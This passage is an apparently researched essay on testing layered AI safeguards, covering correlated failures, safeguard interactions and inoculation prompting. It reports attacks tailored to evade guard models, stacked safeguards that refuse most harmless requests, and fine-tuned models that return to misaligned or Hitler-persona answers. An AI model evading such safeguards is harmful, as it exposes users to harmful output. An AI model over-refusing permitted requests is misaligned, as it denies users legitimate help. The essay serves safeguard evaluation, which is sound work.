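The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testing safeguards both individually and in combination in its report on frontier mitigations. Testing them individually helps developers find a component's weaknesses, catch problems early and make targeted improvements. Testing them in combination shows more clearly how the system will behave in realistic use, and can expose vulnerabilities that appear only when components that work well alone operate together. The Forum also mentions early efforts to model how much a whole set of mitigations reduces risk compared with an unmitigated baseline. In the invented example, that reduction would be the joint fall of 0.384.

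Testing a component by itself does not always measure its stand-alone effect. The Forum's examples of individual tests include measuring a classifier's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful items it catches). According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks in one of Meta's own datasets and AlignmentCheck caught 83% in another. On AgentDojo, PromptGuard 2 alone reduced successful attacks by 57% and AlignmentCheck alone by 84%. The detection rates come from different datasets, so they can't fairly rank the two guards, but a buyer who had only those rates would probably have picked the guard that reduced attacks less on AgentDojo.

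Testing each safeguard alone and then the full stack also leaves some effects unmeasured. With three safeguards, these tests and a test of the unprotected model cover five of the eight configurations. They give the three stand-alone effects and the joint effect, but no leave-one-out effect, which the developer would need before removing a safeguard. Measuring the leave-one-out effects requires testing the three missing configurations, which are the pairs. With six safeguards, the stand-alone and leave-one-out effects together take 14 configurations, while exact main effects and Shapley shares take all 64 unless the evaluator is willing to assume that some interactions are absent.

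## Why breach rates measured one safeguard at a time do not multiply

In the eight-configuration example, multiplying gave the breach rate of the full stack because each safeguard let through the same fraction of breaches whatever else was on. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their misses are statistically independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than other attacks to get past the second. Usually it is more likely, because an attack that gets past one filter is probably hard to recognise. The pair therefore usually misses more than the 1% that evaluators often expect when they have tested their safeguards only one at a time.

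### The covariance identity

Suppose two safeguards read the same input, and an attempt succeeds only if it gets past both. Let p₁ and p₂ be their breach rates when each works alone. Let ρ be the correlation between two variables, one per safeguard, that equal 1 when an attempt gets past that safeguard and 0 when it does not. Then

joint breach rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This equation follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two safeguards on any set of inputs. Multiplying the two breach rates gives only the first term, p₁p₂. The other term is the covariance, which is zero only when ρ is zero or when one of the safeguards stops everything or nothing.

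If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the covariance of their misses is 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 raises the share of attacks that get past both from 1% to 3.7%. The second filter still stops 63% of the attacks that get past the first, but it would stop 90% if the misses were independent.

Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of safeguards, because the highest possible value depends on the two breach rates. The joint breach rate can't exceed the smaller of the two, p₁, so the correlation ρ can't exceed √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))). For safeguards with breach rates of 0.03 and 0.72, the maximum is 0.11. At that maximum, every attempt that beats the strong safeguard also beats the weak one, even though a correlation of 0.11 looks close to independence.

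### Difficulty as a common cause

Two safeguards can have correlated failures even if neither affects the other and they share no design flaw. It is enough that some prompts are harder to catch than others:

| | Share of prompts | Gets past A | Gets past B | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to catch | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hard to catch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| All prompts | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

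For any particular prompt, the two layers fail independently. Over all prompts, each has a breach rate of 0.50, but the joint rate is 0.41, not the 0.25 that multiplying gives. The identity then gives ρ = 0.64. Each additional layer of the same kind helps less, because it mostly stops easy prompts that the earlier layers already stop. Ten such layers would let through about 17% of prompts, whereas multiplying their breach rates gives 0.1%.

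Reliability engineers faced this problem with redundant software. To guard against programming errors, a company might have separate teams write two versions of the same control program. If each version fails once in a thousand demands, both may still fail together more often than once in a million, because their failures may not be independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed research on this approach in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. Someone therefore has to assess how strongly the failures depend on each other, which they describe as hard.

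The argument came to computer security in Littlewood and Strigini (2004), *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. Let θ₁(x) be the probability that detector 1 misses a particular attack x, and Q₁ its average miss rate over all attacks, with θ₂ and Q₂ defined in the same way for detector 2. If the detectors fail independently on any given attack, then for the next, unknown attack

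P(both miss) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive when the attacks that tend to defeat one detector also tend to defeat the other. In the table it is 0.16, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments on redundant software the covariance was much larger than the product. They also cite earlier models, by Eckhardt and Lee and by Hughes, in which receiving the same inputs is enough to correlate two systems' failures.

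The covariance can also be negative. If layer B in the table were weak on the prompts that A usually blocks and strong on the ones A usually misses, each layer would still have a breach rate of 0.50, but the joint rate would fall to 0.09. Two mediocre filters with opposite weaknesses can therefore have a lower joint breach rate than two good filters with the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for deliberately choosing each layer to be strong where the others are weak.

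They advise measuring miss rates separately for each category of attack. If at least one detector has a constant miss rate within each category, multiplying the rates within categories and then averaging across them gives the correct combined miss rate, as it does in the table. An evaluator who doubts that condition can get an upper bound by taking the smaller of the two miss rates in each category and averaging those. This bound is a useless 0.50 for the layers in the table, but 0.10 for the layers with opposite weaknesses. Both calculations depend on the mix of attacks, which attackers can change.

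### One pair that multiplies and one that does not

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether breach rates multiply for safeguards on AI agents that use tools. These safeguards check each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it runs. One was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked.

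The patterns missed 13.4% of those 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.4% for the two together, close to the 1.3% they actually missed. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplying gives 1.1%, but together they missed 5.2%. By the identity, their misses had a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

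The overlap between safeguards also determined how much improving one of them helped. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rule set, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses). The new patterns caught actions that the judges already caught easily, so the improved rule set caught no more of the actions missed by any group of three judges than the original did. Across the four possible groups of three judges, adding the original rule set caught 86 missed actions in total, while adding the fourth judge caught 22.

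The evidence does not show that text patterns and language models always fail independently. Yang's data were not precise enough to establish independence in a formal test. On a set of risky code snippets from another research team, the pattern-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A safeguard that fails independently can also still be weak. On one of the three collections of actions, the patterns missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked. Nobody was trying to get around these safeguards, whereas a real attacker could look for actions that both kinds miss.

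### Seven safeguards and three questions

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied attackers who tailor their prompts to the safeguards in place. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

Two of the safeguards filter the prompt's text. The likelihood filter blocks text to which the model assigns low probability, and the token-anomaly filter looks for odd surface features. Two more are probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. A guard model, which is a language model with 8 billion parameters, checks both the prompt and the response. A refusal-priming system prompt encourages the model to decline. The perturbation aggregator runs several slightly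 garbled copies of each prompt and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever most copies produced.

The attacks aimed at 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. The main attack was an automated search for effective prompts, and a second used a language model that rewrote its own prompts, with about a thirtieth as many tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times with different random seeds, and an automated grader decided which responses were harmful. The results for Vicuna with one safeguard at a time were:

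| | Breach rate, main attack | Breach rate, second attack | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
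| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Only the guard model made a large difference under the main attack. The aggregator made a small difference, and the other five safeguards left the breach rate within the margin of error of the undefended model's rate.

To ask whether two safeguards "fail together", an evaluator first has to decide what they are failing on. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three estimands:

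- **Same behaviour.** Each safeguard faces prompts tailored to it alone. Do both eventually fail on the same harmful request?
- **Same prompt.** Both safeguards face identical text. Does it get past both? The covariance identity applies here.
- **Assembled stack.** One attacker works against all the safeguards running together. How often does that attacker succeed?

None of these can replace another. The guard model may easily catch a prompt tailored to evade the likelihood filter, so both safeguards can fail on the same behaviour even if no single prompt gets past both. When safeguards run together, one may also alter the text that later ones read. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work described safeguards as failing on the same inputs, when they had measured only whether the safeguards failed on the same behaviours.

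### The same behaviour

A correlation between breaches of two safeguards means little without a baseline, because some behaviours are harder to elicit than others, and that alone would produce a correlation. For their baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model in three separate runs and correlated the lists of behaviours on which each run succeeded. The three pairwise correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. These runs had no safeguard, so a pair of safeguards would need a clearly higher correlation to suggest a shared weakness.

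No pair had one. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the 0.094 spread among the baseline's three estimates. The second attack gave a similar result, with a lower baseline of 0.296.

Differences in difficulty between behaviours explain most of the correlation between safeguards. The mean correlation across the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%, when Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often attacks had elicited each behaviour from the undefended model. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty is the only factor the safeguards share, which predicted a correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. On Llama-2, however, the adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation.

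Most pairs were almost certain to have a correlation near the baseline, because 10 of the 15 consist of two safeguards that had no measurable effect on the breach rate. Attacking a safeguard that stops nothing is effectively attacking the undefended model again. The other five pairs include the aggregator, and their correlations are a little lower, at 0.49 to 0.55. But the aggregator's results also varied the most from run to run, which would lower its correlation with anything. The comparison therefore shows how little these safeguards did against this attack, but it doesn't show whether effective safeguards of different kinds would share weaknesses.

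The breach rates put a low limit on the guard model's correlations with the other safeguards, so values from 0.014 to 0.110 are not evidence that it fails on different behaviours. Its correlation with the likelihood filter is 0.110, about the highest possible with breach rates of 0.03 and 0.72. Nearly every behaviour that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

### The same prompt

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected the final prompts from all eight searches, one for each safeguard and one for the undefended model. They ran these 800 prompts through every safeguard and through the undefended model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. With any one of these four safeguards, a user would have received exactly the same response as from the undefended model for nearly every prompt.

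The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe therefore have a correlation of exactly 1, with a breach rate of 0.735 each. Multiplying those rates would predict a joint rate of 0.54, but the actual joint rate is 0.735. Comparing both safeguards with the undefended model shows that they are correlated because neither had any effect. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that a text filter and an activation probe have the same blind spot.

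Some of the safeguards did better against other attacks. The likelihood filter stopped every prompt from an older style of attack that produces strange-looking text. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were worded plainly, but none of the tailored prompts that the search produced for those requests.

On Llama-2, the same type of probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. The breaches that remained therefore had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer prompts, 295, but many of those would have succeeded. These figures come from a single replicate, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

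### The assembled stack

A developer mostly wants to know how well the whole stack resists attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the seven-safeguard stack directly and breached it on 2.3% of attempts. This rate is indistinguishable from the 3.0% for the guard model alone, so they also tested the other six safeguards together and four pairs of safeguards.

They compared each stack's measured breach rate with an intersection, the share of behaviours that every safeguard in the stack had failed on when tested alone. The intersection should predict the measured rate better than multiplying the breach rates does, because it uses the list of breached behaviours and so accounts for differences in difficulty between them. The next table gives both predictions and a third, which multiplies the undefended rate by the fraction of breaches that each safeguard let through. The intersections and measured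 rates are theirs, and the two products are new calculations from their single-safeguard results.

| Stack | Product of breach rates | Intersection | Undefended rate × fractions let through | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
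| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Multiplying breach rates is by far the worst method. If the breach rate is 0.74 with a useless filter in place, it is below 1 because the model refuses some requests and the attack can't elicit some behaviours. Multiplying six such rates counts those failed attacks six times. Dividing each rate by the undefended rate first avoids this, and the resulting predictions for the pairs are within 0.02 of the measured values. This was an easy test because most of the safeguards let nearly every attack through. When safeguards block more attacks and overlap, as PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck seemed to, the fraction of otherwise successful attacks that each one lets through can also change.

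In every row of the table, the breach rate Alotaibi and Ahmed measured is higher than the one estimated from separate tests. The gap is 0.100 for the six-safeguard stack (0.573 measured, 0.473 estimated) and 0.067 to 0.087 for the pairs. All five gaps are statistically significant. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions between the combined safeguards, and conclude that an estimate from separate tests is a best case.

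### How much of the gap would appear with no safeguards

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it appears from the significance tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not report the following check, but readers can do it with their published figures.

Take two runs of the attack on the undefended model. Each succeeds on 0.74 of behaviours, and the correlation between them is 0.62. By the identity, both succeed on

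0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

of behaviours. Now suppose someone assembles a stack from two safeguards that do nothing. An attack on it would succeed 74% of the time, while the intersection of the two separate tests would predict 67%. The gap of 0.07 would look like an interaction, though there are no working safeguards to interact. Three of the four gaps reported for pairs are between 0.067 and 0.073, and the largest is 0.087, so most or all of each could arise in this way.

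The gap appears because the attack succeeds partly by luck. An intersection counts a behaviour only if two separate searches both succeed on it, whereas an attack on the assembled stack needs only one search to succeed. Significance tests can't reveal this problem, because the measured rate and the intersection really do differ, and would differ even if the safeguards were inert.

With six safeguards the effect is larger. Six undefended runs would all succeed on only about 0.48 to 0.56 of behaviours, depending on the assumed distribution of difficulty. A stack of six safeguards that did nothing would therefore show a gap of around 0.2, twice the reported 0.100. On Llama-2, the six-safeguard stack had a breach rate of 0.063 and the intersection was 0.013, a gap of 0.05. The undefended rate there was 0.147 and the baseline correlation was 0.304, so just two undefended runs would both succeed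 on 0.06 of behaviours, a gap of almost 0.09.

Interactions may still have raised the breach rates somewhat, but these comparisons can't show it. The study's public data include the results of all three undefended runs, so researchers could get a better baseline by intersecting two of them and comparing the result with the third. The advice to attack the assembled stack still holds, because the intersection predicted the stack's breach rate badly.

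The error can also go the other way, with the intersection higher than the breach rate measured on the full stack. In the study's August 2026 version, the intersection for six safeguards was 0.190, but the direct attack on the stack failed on all 100 behaviours because the search never found a prompt that satisfied every filter at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the filters' thresholds on the same harmless prompts they later used for testing. Resetting the thresholds on separate text made the token-anomaly filter much more permissive and raised its breach rate from 0.35 to 0.64, so the original thresholds probably explain part of the reversal. The failed search also shows only that this attacker found nothing with this number of tries.

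### False refusals

The evidence for interaction is much better on harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 100 of them through each of seven safeguards separately, and 60 were refused by at least one. With all seven running together, 83 were refused, made up of the same 60 and 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

Chance in a search can't explain this result, because the harmless prompts were not optimised and the same ones went through every configuration. The gap was identical in all three replicates. Most likely, the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model generates its answer, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone.

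Multiplying also works badly here. If the seven safeguards had refused requests independently, they would have refused 81 between them. This is close to the measured 83 only by coincidence, because the calculation counts the undefended model's 8 refusals seven times. Counting them once lowers the prediction to about 68. In the separate tests, the safeguards refused 60 requests between them, so their refusals overlapped more than independence would predict. Combining the safeguards then added more new refusals than this overlap had removed, which brought the total to 83.

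On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests predicted a false refusal rate of 90%, but the stack refused 99.5%. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because both sets consist of requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, the middle-layer probe's threshold was meant to block 1% of general instructions, but 26 of the 100 requests in the first set got no answer when the probe was on. Even so, the trade-off was poor. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards refused 82 of those 100 harmless requests and still let 57% of the attacks through.

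### A different attack reverses the ranking

The guard model cut the breach rate from 0.74 to 0.03 under the main attack. Under the second attack, the breach rate with the guard model was 0.19. The second attack had far fewer tries, so more search can't explain its higher breach rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this attack rewrote requests into forms that the guard model classified as harmless.

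Under the second attack, about 81% of attempts against the guard model failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. With the guard, the breach rate was 4% of the undefended model's rate under the main attack and about 87% of it under the second. The refusal-priming prompt was useless under the main attack but cut the breach rate from 0.22 to 0.07 under the second, the best result of the seven. An evaluator who ran only one attack would have chosen the wrong safeguard for the other.

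Even the breach rate for a single safeguard can depend on how good the search for attack prompts happened to be. On Llama-2, the breach rate was 0.50 with the aggregator and 0.15 with no safeguard, mostly because the search against the aggregator found stronger prompts. When those prompts were used in both conditions, the breach rate was 0.53 with the aggregator and 0.42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

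### Grading errors and the limits of weak models

The automated grader was unreliable enough to affect small differences in breach rates. When it judged the same response twice, it changed its verdict on whether the response was a breach 4.7% of the time. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second model classified 167 of those as breaches. Counting all 240 as harmless would have lowered the breach rates by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards.

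One of the two researchers also labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the automated verdicts, and found 494 breaches where the graders had found 402. With the human labels, the baseline correlation fell to 0.594 and no pair had a higher one, so the main comparison doesn't depend on the grader, though it still relies on one person's judgement of what counts as harmful.

The study covers two small models from 2023, one benchmark of harmful behaviours and only single-turn attacks. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, because a correlation between failures can be measured only if failures are common. On Llama-2, where the undefended model failed on about 15% of behaviours, the three baseline correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too wide a range to use as a baseline for any pair. The attack on the full stack of seven safeguards found no breach in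 300 attempts.

Most safeguard stacks around current models are in that position. Suppose two safeguards each let through 1% of attempts. If their failures are independent, about 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, about 11 in 10,000 do. An evaluator who ran 300 attempts would most likely see none get past both in either case.

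## How one safeguard changes what another does

One safeguard can change what another does with the same request. It can block the request before it reaches the other, alter the other's input, or change how the model responds to the other. If both work by training the model, the later one can also undo some of what the earlier one achieved. Two filters can fail together even if neither affects the other, because some attacks are hard to catch.

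### When an earlier block leaves nothing to do

When an input filter blocks a request, the model writes no answer for the output filter to check. The output filter therefore has no effect on that request, however good it is.

For a given harmful request, let m be 1 if the model would answer it harmfully, a be 1 if it gets past the input filter, and b be 1 if the answer gets past the output filter. Each is 0 otherwise. The outcome is m with neither filter, ma with the input filter only, mb with the output filter only, and mab with both. The interaction for this request is

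mab − ma − mb + m = m(1 − a)(1 − b).

This equals 1 if the model would have answered harmfully and each filter alone would have stopped the breach. Averaged over all requests, the interaction is therefore the share of attempts that each filter would have stopped on its own. It can't be negative, so safeguards that only block can overlap but can't reinforce each other, and neither can raise the breach rate. If a test with a fixed set of prompts shows otherwise, and chance can't explain it, at least one safeguard is doing something besides blocking. Similarly, a stack of safeguards that only block refuses a harmless request exactly when at least one of them would refuse it alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed found 23 extra false refusals in their full stack, which violates this rule.

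The order of two safeguards that only block requests doesn't affect which requests get through, but it does affect how many blocks each one logs. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, filter A would block 80, filter B would block 70, and both would block 60. B logs 70 blocks if it runs first and 10 if it runs second. When it runs second, its success rate is also biased, because it blocks only 50% of the 20 requests that reach it but would block 70% of all 100.

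*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) proposes using two language models in sequence to protect email agents, but leaves testing this to future work. The first model would screen all mail for phishing, and the second would check only the mail that the first approved. Litvak suggests Qwen 3 as the second model because it catches a type of phishing that most of the others miss. But Qwen 3 wrongly blocked 38.8% of legitimate mail with one detection prompt and 43.3% with another. A pair that included Qwen 3 would wrongly block at least as much, because the pair would block every legitimate email that either model would block alone.

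### When a system prompt changes what a detector reads

A system prompt affects the model's answer, which an output filter reads. It also affects the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer and that probes use to classify requests. The activations for each word depend on the text before it, so the same request produces different activations after a different system prompt.

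In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much 20 system prompts changed the activations in 17 models. They counted a layer as changed if its similarity score fell below 0.95, where 1 means the activations have the same structure with and without the prompt. Prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of layers on average. Safety prompts changed 7%, hardly more than the 5% for near-empty prompts.

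A new persona therefore seems more likely to disturb a probe than a new safety instruction is. But Usama and Chang did not test any detectors, and their similarity score does not change when all the activations rotate together. A linear probe measures the activations along one fixed direction, so such a rotation could make the probe inaccurate while the score stayed at 1.

A probe may still work after moderate rotation of the direction it reads. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the direction that distinguishes harmful requests rotated by up to 35° during further training, yet probes trained on the original models still ranked requests about as accurately. However, a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another.

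Adding a system prompt can make a probe catch far fewer harmful requests, even if the probe still ranks requests just as accurately. Suppose the probe's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and 37% of harmful ones. If a new system prompt lowers every score by 0.5, the ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags only 20% of harmful requests. Recalibrating the probe by lowering its threshold to 1.83 restores the original performance. An evaluator who left the threshold at 2.33 would wrongly conclude that the prompt and the probe work badly together.

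Recalibration doesn't always work. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors, once they accumulated, cut a probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false alarm rate, and that a new threshold alone could not recover the loss. The disturbance was largest at the mistyped word and faded quickly over the words that followed. Adding text after the user's message diluted the disturbance without making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Some developers already put a reminder there to protect the model against prompt injection, and it might also make a probe more reliable.

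### Two security instructions for one email agent

Litvak's main experiment tested 11 models with ten system prompts on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, all synthetic. The model acts as an email agent that decides whether to follow the links in a message or block it. In a smaller factorial experiment on two Gemini models, Litvak separately varied the system prompt, which describes the agent's role, and the user prompt, which accompanies each email. Each was either neutral or security-oriented. Recall is the share of phishing emails that the agent blocked:

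| Model | System prompt | Recall with neutral user prompt | Recall with security user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Security | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral | 45.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Security | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the security system prompt raises recall by 45.7 points (from 52.8 to 98.5) with the neutral user prompt and by 18.3 points (from 67.4 to 85.7) with the security user prompt. Its main effect is the average of these two changes, +32.0 points. The security user prompt raises recall by 14.6 points with the neutral system prompt but lowers it by 12.8 points with the security system prompt. These changes nearly cancel, so its main effect is +0.9 points, which makes the prompt look almost ineffective even though it changes recall substantially in both cases.

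The interaction is 85.7 − 98.5 − 67.4 + 52.8 = −27.4 points. Because recall counts successes instead of breaches, a negative value means that the two prompts together raise recall by less than the sum of their separate gains. About half of this shortfall was unavoidable. Recall was already 98.5% with the security system prompt, so the user prompt could have added at most 1.5 points, and the interaction could not have been above −13.1. If the user prompt had been redundant, the interaction would have been −14.6. The other 12.8 points arose because adding a second security instruction let more phishing through, which could not have happened if both prompts only blocked phishing.

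Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern with a smaller reversal. The user prompt adds 26.0 points with the neutral system prompt but subtracts 4.7 with the security one, an interaction of −30.7 points.

Litvak notes that the security system prompt's main effect on Gemini 3 Flash is 35.6 times that of the security user prompt. The ratio is this large mainly because the user prompt's effects with and without the system prompt nearly cancel. Used alone, the system prompt adds about three times as much recall as the user prompt on Gemini 3 Flash, and about twice as much on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

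### More blocking or better judgement

An instruction can raise recall by making the model better at recognising phishing, or by making it more likely to block any email. Litvak's most cautious system prompt let through only 7% of phishing on average across the 11 models, but it also blocked 57% of legitimate mail. The Gemini results cover only recall, so the 12.8-point loss may have come with fewer false alarms.

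Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects using signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A model with a higher d′ is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model with a lower criterion, c, refuses more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt. The type of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that favoured refusing than under prompts that favoured answering. Three of the models were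 commercial and were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open models.

The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that change raises refusals from 74% to 82% of harmful requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% of harmless ones. A second shift of the same size would add only about 6 percentage points for harmful requests but 4 for harmless ones. Two such instructions therefore interact in their effect on the refusal rate, even if each moves the criterion by the same amount regardless of the other.

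The same distinction matters for Litvak's finding that narrow instructions can hurt capable models. One prompt told the agent to check above all whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links. It greatly improved weak detectors, raising GPT-4o-mini's recall from an average of 32.8% under six general prompts to 93.7%. But recall fell by 19.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9.7 for GPT-5.2 and 6.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Litvak, these models already weighed several signs of phishing, and the instruction made them rely on one.

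Much of the loss could also come from the model blocking mail less indiscriminately. Under the general prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing but also blocked 81.2% of legitimate mail. With the best of Litvak's optimised prompts, it caught 90.9% of phishing and blocked only 7.1% of legitimate mail, which most users would consider a great improvement.

Better evidence for Litvak's explanation comes from 73 phishing emails whose sender and link domains matched. Averaged over all models, recall on these emails fell from 81.2% with a minimal prompt to 43.1% with the domain-matching prompt. On the other phishing emails, the domain-matching prompt raised recall from 54.9% to 84.6%. A general change in willingness to block would have moved both figures in the same direction. The models could recognise most of the matching-domain emails as phishing, but the domain-matching instruction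 led them to trust many of them.

### When fine-tuning reverses a safety prompt

Comparing Litvak's 11 models can't show how training changes the effect of a prompt, because the models differ in much besides training. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, varied the training themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a model with safety training, on grade-school maths problems, either with or without a standard safety prompt before each problem. They then sent each version 400 harmful requests, again with and without the safety prompt. The breach rates were:

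| Fine-tuning on maths | No safety prompt in use | Safety prompt in use | Change due to the prompt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75% | 0.00% | −2.75 points |
| Without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% | −9.92 points |
| With the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | +11.25 points |

The same safety prompt prevents nearly all breaches in one fine-tuned model and more than doubles them in the other. The figures for both models are averages over three training runs, which varied far too little to explain the reversal. The prompt's main effect, averaged across the two fine-tuned models, is +0.7 points, so an evaluator who looked only at that number would think the prompt had no effect.

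A likely reason is that fine-tuning on maths teaches the model to answer whatever it is asked, especially when the input has the same format as in training. If every training example begins with the safety prompt, that prompt becomes a cue to comply. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it in deployment. In their experiment, this modestly reduced the share of maths problems the model solved, from 33.5% with the prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment to 30.0%.

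In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) deliberately use a mismatch between training and deployment. During fine-tuning, they request an unwanted trait in the system prompt, and they remove that prompt afterwards. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 models trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

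The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrowly bad, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the problem in later tests without that prompt.

This protection can disappear when a deployed model has a system prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in this way also gave misaligned answers after harmless prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A developer who adds such a prompt as a precaution could therefore make an inoculated model more likely to give misaligned answers.

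In another of their experiments, the training data led GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a particular format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most of the training runs, but putting the inoculation prompt back raised it to nearly 100%. Even a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

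Wording alone is an unreliable guide to which system prompts are risky. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured misaligned answers under many system prompts. The average rate was 1.2% with an empty prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored. Prompts that produced activations similar to those in training tended to bring back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording and meaning. Developers could use activation similarity to choose which system prompts to test first, although these correlations don't show that the activations cause the misalignment to return.

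*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy, which is to train the inoculated model further so that its answers with the inoculation prompt match its answers without it. It evaluates each model both with and without the prompt; testing only without it would miss the problem.

### Training that undoes earlier training

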